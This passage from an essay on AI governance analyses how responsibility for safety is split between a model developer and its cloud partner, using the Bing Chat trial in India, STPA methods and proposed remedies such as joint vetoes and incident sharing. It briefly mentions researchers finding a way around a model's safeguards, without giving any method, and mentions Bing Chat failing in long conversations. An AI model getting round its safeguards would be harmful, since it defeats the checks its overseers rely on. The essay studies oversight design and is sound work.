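The best reason for putting all the duties on one firm is that it can't blame the other. The victim and the regulator know whom to approach, and the chosen firm has a strong reason to get what it needs from its partner. If Microsoft were solely responsible for everything Copilot did, it would insist on seeing OpenAI's test results before a launch and might refuse to launch without them. OpenAI and Microsoft are large, well-advised companies that can rearrange the costs by contract. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the party that deploys an AI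 agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. They warn that firms may hold back from using agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk.

Reed and colleagues argue for dividing the duties. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how others will use it. The firm in the middle adapts the model, and the user understands the task but may not know about weaknesses found earlier. Some knowledge stays inside one firm for commercial reasons. Some risks appear only when the parts interact, so no firm could have seen them alone. They conclude that the regulated user should keep the main responsibility, while others bear duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft helped fund the research, although the proposal would give companies like Microsoft some new duties as well as relieve them of others.

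The facts of Bing Chat support Reed and colleagues, since neither firm could directly change both the model's training and the length of its conversations. The argument for holding a single firm responsible is stronger on incentives, but it depends on that firm being able to bargain for information, which Microsoft probably could do but an insurer with an Azure account could not.

For a partner product, making the two firms jointly liable to the victim while giving each its own duties keeps most of the benefits of both approaches, and EU law is moving towards this combination. It is harder to decide what duties the host of a model should have. The AI Act gives Microsoft hardly any safety duties as a host, but making it responsible for everything its Azure customers build would push it to read far more of their traffic. A narrower duty to tell the developer about serious misuse and carry out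 a lawful recall would fit what a host can do, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 clearly imposes it.

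## How responsibility gaps arise and how they might be closed

A responsibility gap exists when harm can occur and no party has both the duty and the means to prevent it. Contracts and statutes can leave gaps that no one notices until something goes wrong. Engineers who use STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents, look for these gaps in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) divides STPA into four steps: deciding which losses to prevent, drawing the control loops, listing the ways each control action could be unsafe, and working out what could cause each of them.

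### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the types with an airliner's automatic brakes. The controller may fail to give a needed command, for example if the brakes do not come on when the aircraft lands. It may give a command wrongly, for example if the brakes come on during a normal take-off. This type also includes braking too weakly, or on one side only, which turns the aircraft. The controller may give the right command at the wrong time, for example if the brakes come on several seconds too late after touchdown, or it may give commands in the wrong order. Finally, it may stop a command too soon, for example if the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down enough, or continue it for too long. This last type applies only to actions that continue over time.

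Leveson and Thomas claim the list is provably complete. This is plausible because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong only in its content, timing or duration.

The analyst must describe the real circumstances that make an action unsafe, not what the controller believes. For example, applying the brakes during take-off is an unsafe control action. If the software wrongly registers that the aircraft is landing, that is a possible cause, which the analyst looks for in the next step. The analyst assumes the worst case, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. A cloud partner using STPA would have to list a premature release even if its filters would probably catch the harmful answers. The method does not estimate how likely each error is, so a firm can use it to identify what to protect against but not to decide where to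 spend most of its money.

### When two controllers share a process

An analyst who lists each controller's errors separately can miss errors that arise between controllers. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) cites the researcher Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers act on the same process or on processes that share a boundary. One study of the steel industry found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, which made up a small share of all work areas. At one plant, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

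The same failure can occur among highly trained people. A launch vehicle carrying a Milstar military satellite lost control because a tape loaded into its software contained wrong values. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because every group involved in testing assumed that another group had. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of a line, while the controller for the area north of it thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too.

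Two parties that share control can also cause harm when both are paying attention. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the automatic collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One pilot obeyed the system and the other the controller. They would have avoided the collision if both had obeyed the system or both had obeyed the controller.

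Leveson also cites the researcher Faverge, who linked such failures to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. A developer's engineer and a cloud partner's engineer have no common manager. The joint board was the nearest substitute for OpenAI and Microsoft.

Shared control has some advantages. Leveson and Thomas note that it may be wise to let several operators abort an operation directly, because a danger may leave no time to go through a chain of command. But each operator may then assume another will act. A strict chain of command makes duties clearer, but the controller at the top reacts more slowly and has to rely on the one below.

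Two doctoral theses from MIT extend STPA to these problems. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, adds four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority, communication and predictability. Kopeikin (2024) looks for unsafe combinations of control actions and considers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Both compared their methods with earlier analyses of the same systems and reported finding causes that the earlier analyses had missed. These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that using the methods will reduce accidents.

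Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination also requires more than communication. Someone who receives a message may still not know what to do about it. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) observed trainee operators who took turns in two roles. The trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, which delayed their work. OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft before the Bing Chat launch could have been ambiguous in the same way. Microsoft might have taken it as advice from a supplier when OpenAI meant it as an objection from a partner in the safety review.

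### A trial in one country

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and its cloud partner already has a copy. A joint board must approve any release. The partner runs a search engine and wants to try the model on users in one country. The control action is "expose the new model to users in that country", and the loss to prevent is harm from behaviour that nobody has found or contained. This example simplifies the Indian trial, and the false beliefs described here are possibilities, not findings about what anyone at Microsoft or OpenAI thought.

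Skipping a trial or delaying a release can be unsafe. If the partner launches a model worldwide without a trial, a fault that a few thousand people would have revealed reaches everybody at once. If the new model repairs a dangerous fault in the old one, every week of delay leaves users with that fault. The partner could make this error by deciding against a trial, the developer by withholding an improved copy, and the board by taking months to answer. Each might think its choice was safe if it believed that laboratory tests had already found whatever users would find. A record comparing predictions from earlier tests with users' later reports would correct this belief. The partner would have to supply most of that record, because it receives the users' complaints.

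The partner gives the command wrongly if it exposes a copy that should never reach the public, such as an early version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can contribute by delivering the wrong copy, and it could make the same error on its own service. Because the copy has the same name as the one in the board's file, both firms may believe that the board reviewed it. The missing feedback is a check of the model actually in use. The firms could compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change, and have the public-facing machines compare it with the fingerprint of the approved copy. The check would also need to cover the system prompt and filter settings.

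The partner can also expose an acceptable model to the public too early, before the board has decided or before the filters work. The developer would share responsibility for the error if it pressed the board to approve the model before the partner had finished testing the product. The partner's team may believe that a small trial is not a deployment and needs no approval. The board could correct that belief only if the team asked. Feedback that doesn't depend on a question would work better, such as an automatic notice to both the team and the board whenever somebody assigns public traffic to a model without an approval on file.

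A team may even regard early exposure as a safety measure. In February 2023 Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice-president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the remark and argues instead that companies should keep new products in the lab until they have fully tested them. Mehdi's reasoning, like Kevin Scott's, justifies a trial only after the firm has dealt with the faults its testers found, so the team needs to see an up-to-date list of those faults before the trial starts.

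The Indian trial could have been either of these last two errors, and the public record does not show which. Microsoft exposed the model too early if the board would eventually have approved it, and should not have exposed it at all if the board would have refused.

Exposure can also last too long. The partner makes this error if it keeps the trial running after users report serious faults, and the developer makes it if it learns of a fault on its own service and does not ask the partner to stop. Each firm may believe the trial is going well because it has heard no complaints. Users do complain in the scenario, as they did in India, but their complaints go to support staff who have never heard of the trial. The firms would need to label the chatbot as experimental, give its users a way to report problems, and name a person at each firm who reads the reports.

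Ending the trial too soon is a subtler error. After two quiet weeks of ordinary use, the partner might conclude that the model is safe and launch the product everywhere. If nearly all the conversations were short, the partner would have learned little about long ones, where Bing Chat later failed. The missing feedback is a count of what the trial covered, including how many conversations ran past 15 or 20 questions and in which languages.

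Kopeikin's combinations matter because two firms can each make a choice that is sensible on its own assumptions and still cause harm together, which an analyst who examined either firm alone might miss. The developer sends the partner an early copy of a model for testing, assuming that only employees will use it. The partner gives its trial users the latest copy it has received, assuming that the developer would not send anything unfit for use. Each choice would be safe if its assumption were true, but together they give users an unfinished model.

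### How much a second review adds

Defenders of divided control reply that having two firms review a model is safer than having one. The following figures are made up for illustration.

Suppose the developer's review and the partner's review each catch 80 per cent of a model's faults. If the reviews are independent, the developer misses 20 per cent of the faults and the partner misses 20 per cent of those, so 4 per cent reach users. If the partner only reads and accepts the developer's results, 20 per cent reach users. If the firms call the release a "test" and exempt it from both reviews, all the faults reach users.

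Real reviews probably lie between independence and complete reliance. If the partner misses 60 per cent of the faults that the developer missed, 12 per cent of all faults reach users. The partner could miss that many because both firms use the same public benchmarks, or because the faults that one team misses tend to be hard for anyone to find.

Exempting some releases from review can let more faults through than weaknesses in the reviews themselves. Suppose one release in ten counts as a test and skips both reviews, and that exempt releases have as many faults as the others. If the reviews are independent and together miss 4 per cent of faults, an average of 13.6 per cent of faults reach users (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100). Improving both reviews until each catches 90 per cent lowers the average only to 10.9 per cent. Defining "deployment" precisely enough to close the exemption lowers it to 4 per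 cent without improving either review.

The arithmetic treats all faults as equal and assumes that the firms repair every fault they find. It also counts faults rather than the people affected, which makes small trials look worse than they are, because a fault that reaches 500 users usually does less damage than one that reaches 50 million.

Two reviews are still useful when the firms look for different things. A developer can test for dangerous knowledge in a version of the model that rarely refuses, and a partner can test the finished product, including its search results and filters. In 2026, for example, Amazon's researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic thought the finding minor. But as the Milstar groups show, a second layer of review can weaken the first, because a reviewer who expects somebody else to check may check less carefully. To get the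 benefit of two reviews, each firm should record its own findings before it reads the other's.

### Accounts of divided responsibility

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the **problem of many hands** in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where many people and organisations contribute to one system. The danger is that people can easily shift blame or lose track of it altogether (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025).

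Investigators identified 130 factors in the Black Hawk shootdown, but the military court-martialled only one officer, and he was acquitted. Leveson concludes that the more people learn about an accident, the harder it is to find one person responsible and the easier it is to find ways to prevent the next one. In India, the contributors would include whoever supplied the model, whoever put it into the trial, whoever handled the complaints and whoever at OpenAI learned of the trial and kept quiet. The problem of many hands explains why blaming any one of them seems unsatisfactory, but it is less useful for explaining why the trial began, since that may have needed only one decision by one team.

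In a 2023 paper, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh introduced the **accountability horizon**, the point in an algorithmic supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see who is involved or what they are doing. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues express a similar idea mathematically. The owner of a component knows about other components only up to a certain number of links away, and those beyond that limit may interact in ways the owner cannot detect. For instance, a firm might fine-tune a model without knowing that the same data was used in its original training, and then trust the result too much on that kind of data.

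The horizon describes a hosted model well, since OpenAI can't see the policyholders who use an insurer's assistant on Azure. It fits the India case less well, because Microsoft, as OpenAI's direct partner, was only one link away in the supply chain. A duty to report might have helped there, but a shorter chain would not have.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers and described a pattern of **dislocated accountability** in a 2023 paper. The engineers often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or were beyond their power to address. Each built one module among many and tended to think the ethical work belonged to whoever came before or after them. This explains how conscientious people can leave a gap. The Bing team could have believed that making the model safe was OpenAI's job, while OpenAI's staff believed that Microsoft would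 make the product safe. Dislocated accountability would not explain a deliberate breach of the rule.

None of these ideas fully explains why people at OpenAI did so little after they found out. The balance of power between the firms may explain it. Hopkins, Klyman and their colleagues argue that the lack of planning in AI supply chains has let participants assume they have minimal responsibility, which benefits the powerful ones and puts others at risk. On this view, some gaps persist because closing them would disadvantage an influential firm, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

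Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that mapping the links between organisations is a necessary step towards accountability. They used more than 13,000 documents to build a public dataset of relationships among about 9,700 organisations. A regulator could use it to see who supplies whom. But public documents omit private deals, as the researchers acknowledge, so a map may show that Microsoft receives OpenAI's models without showing who must approve their use.

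Microsoft had the means to prevent the Indian trial. If the rule in force in 2022 covered limited trials, Microsoft also had the duty to prevent it and broke the rule. Otherwise, the firms had left a responsibility gap.

### Testing the remedies

The table applies the main proposals to the one-country trial.

| Remedy | Would it prevent a trial without approval? | Would it shorten a trial that was going badly? | Main cost |
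|---|---|---|---|
| Developer has final authority | Only if it also controls access to the weights | Only if it hears about the faults | Developer can hold back a competitor's product |
| Partner has final authority | No, the partner can approve its own trial | Yes, if complaints reach the right people | Developer cannot stop misuse of its model |
| Joint veto | Only if the partner's team asks | No, unless either firm can also order a stop | Delay and deadlock |
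| Weights only after approval | Yes, for a model the partner does not yet have | No | Partner cannot build or test the product beforehand |
| Mandatory sharing of incidents | No | Yes, once somebody recognises an incident | Loss of confidentiality, and false alarms |
| Outside audit | Not directly, though the risk of discovery may deter it | Only if the auditor checks continuously | Fees, and outsiders' access to secrets |

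Giving one company final authority would make it clear whether a warning was an order. The developer is the natural choice to judge what the model can do, but it could not enforce its decisions while the partner held the weights, ran the machines and served the users, just as the joint board could not in India. The partner can enforce its own decisions, but if it had held final authority, it could have approved the Indian trial itself, making the trial authorized but no safer.

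Under a joint veto, a model could be released only if the firms agreed. This would not have stopped a team that believed its trial was exempt, so the firms would also have to define deployment as starting when the first member of the public gets access. A veto also increases the risk of wrongly withholding a safe model. Suppose each firm's review wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe models. Two independent reviews with a veto each would block 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), and three would block about 27 per cent.

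If every cloud partner could veto every release, Microsoft could delay a launch on Amazon's platform, and vice versa. A narrower veto would avoid this by letting each partner block a model only on its own platform, while the developer could block a release on any of them. The developer could still abuse its veto to protect its own chatbot from competition with a partner's, so it should have to give a written safety reason that an outsider can check.

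Starting and stopping a trial also need different rules. Requiring both firms to approve a trial before it exposes users lets the firms correct each other, but requiring both to approve ending it would leave users exposed while they argued. Leveson and Thomas's case for letting several operators abort an operation applies here. Either firm should be able to suspend a trial at once, and both should have to agree before it resumes. The same rule would be harder to justify for a finished product, because businesses and public services may depend on it and a mistaken shutdown could hurt them.

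Withholding the weights until the board approves is the strongest protection against a repeat of what happened in India, because the partner cannot give the public access to a model it does not have. But Microsoft's testers needed GPT-4 months before release to find its faults and design the filters. The developer could let testers send prompts to a copy that it controls, through accounts that cannot carry public traffic. This would support most product work, though not research that requires access to the weights. This arrangement is less secure if the developer trains the model on the partner's computers. The developer would then need the power to grant and remove access inside the partner's data centre, and the partner would have to agree not to bypass those controls.

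Withholding the weights also works only once per model, because after the partner has an approved copy, it can extend the trial to another country, remove a filter or retrain the model. The firms would have to decide which changes require a new approval. Reviewing every edit to a system prompt would overwhelm the board, but with no further reviews the product would soon differ from the one it approved. A sensible division would let small changes proceed under automatic tests and send changes in the weights, the available tools or the number of users back for review.

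Sharing incident reports is the most effective remedy for a trial that lasts too long. Existing laws mainly direct reports to public authorities, so the firms would need their own rule for reporting to each other. It should cover breaches of procedure as well as harm. If Rosie Campbell was right that the model in India posed no huge risk, a rule limited to serious harm might not have covered the incident. The rule would fail if the partner did not know what it had received, as happened with the complaints on Microsoft's forum. Sharing could expose customers' data and commercial plans, and competitors may need legal advice before they exchange such information. The firms could reduce these problems by limiting each report to the model version, the behaviour, the number of users and the action taken.

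An outside auditor could find trials that neither firm had reported by first establishing which models are running on the machines that serve the public, then looking for the matching approvals. An auditor who started from a list of official releases would miss any trial that the partner's team had never classed as a release. People made a similar mistake before the Milstar launch, when they tested the software but not the tape that flew. An annual audit would have found the Indian trial only after it ended. Automatic checks between visits would be quicker, and the auditor could spend the visit testing whether those checks worked. The auditor would need access to both firms' records to see the whole arrangement.

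### A combination and its costs

The remedies work better together because each can catch failures that another misses. Under a reasonable arrangement, both firms would have to approve a new model before any member of the public uses it, and a technical lock would enforce this. Either firm could suspend a trial, the firms would share incidents promptly, and an auditor could inspect both. The lock matters most for India's problem, because it works even when the team sincerely believes the rule does not apply.

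The arrangement would slow releases, and delay can be harmful when the new model is safer than the old one. The firms could offer a faster route for small trials with a fixed number of users, an end date, known faults listed in advance and a named person reading complaints. The board could promise an answer within a few days. The faster route would still have to include a review, however brief, or it would become the exemption that did so much damage in the illustrative calculation. Either firm should be able to install an urgent repair immediately, but the board should examine it soon afterwards, or teams would learn to call their ordinary updates urgent repairs.

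Preparing the analysis need not take long. Pennington and her colleagues report spending 54 hours using Johnson's extension of STPA to model an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted one. A frontier model has more users and changes more often, so its analysis might take several times as long, but even a few hundred hours would be little compared with the months developers spend on testing. Most of the delay would come from waiting for the two firms to agree.

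Smaller developers would bear more of the cost. OpenAI and Microsoft can afford lawyers, auditors and staff for a joint board, but a young company with one promising model may have to accept whatever terms a large cloud company offers. Requiring every developer to negotiate separately with every cloud company would favour established firms. Standard contract terms and a single audit accepted by all cloud companies would help. The duties could also apply only to the most capable models, which would spare most small firms, but somebody would have to decide which models qualify. If the firm releasing the model decides alone, it could exempt itself from the duties.
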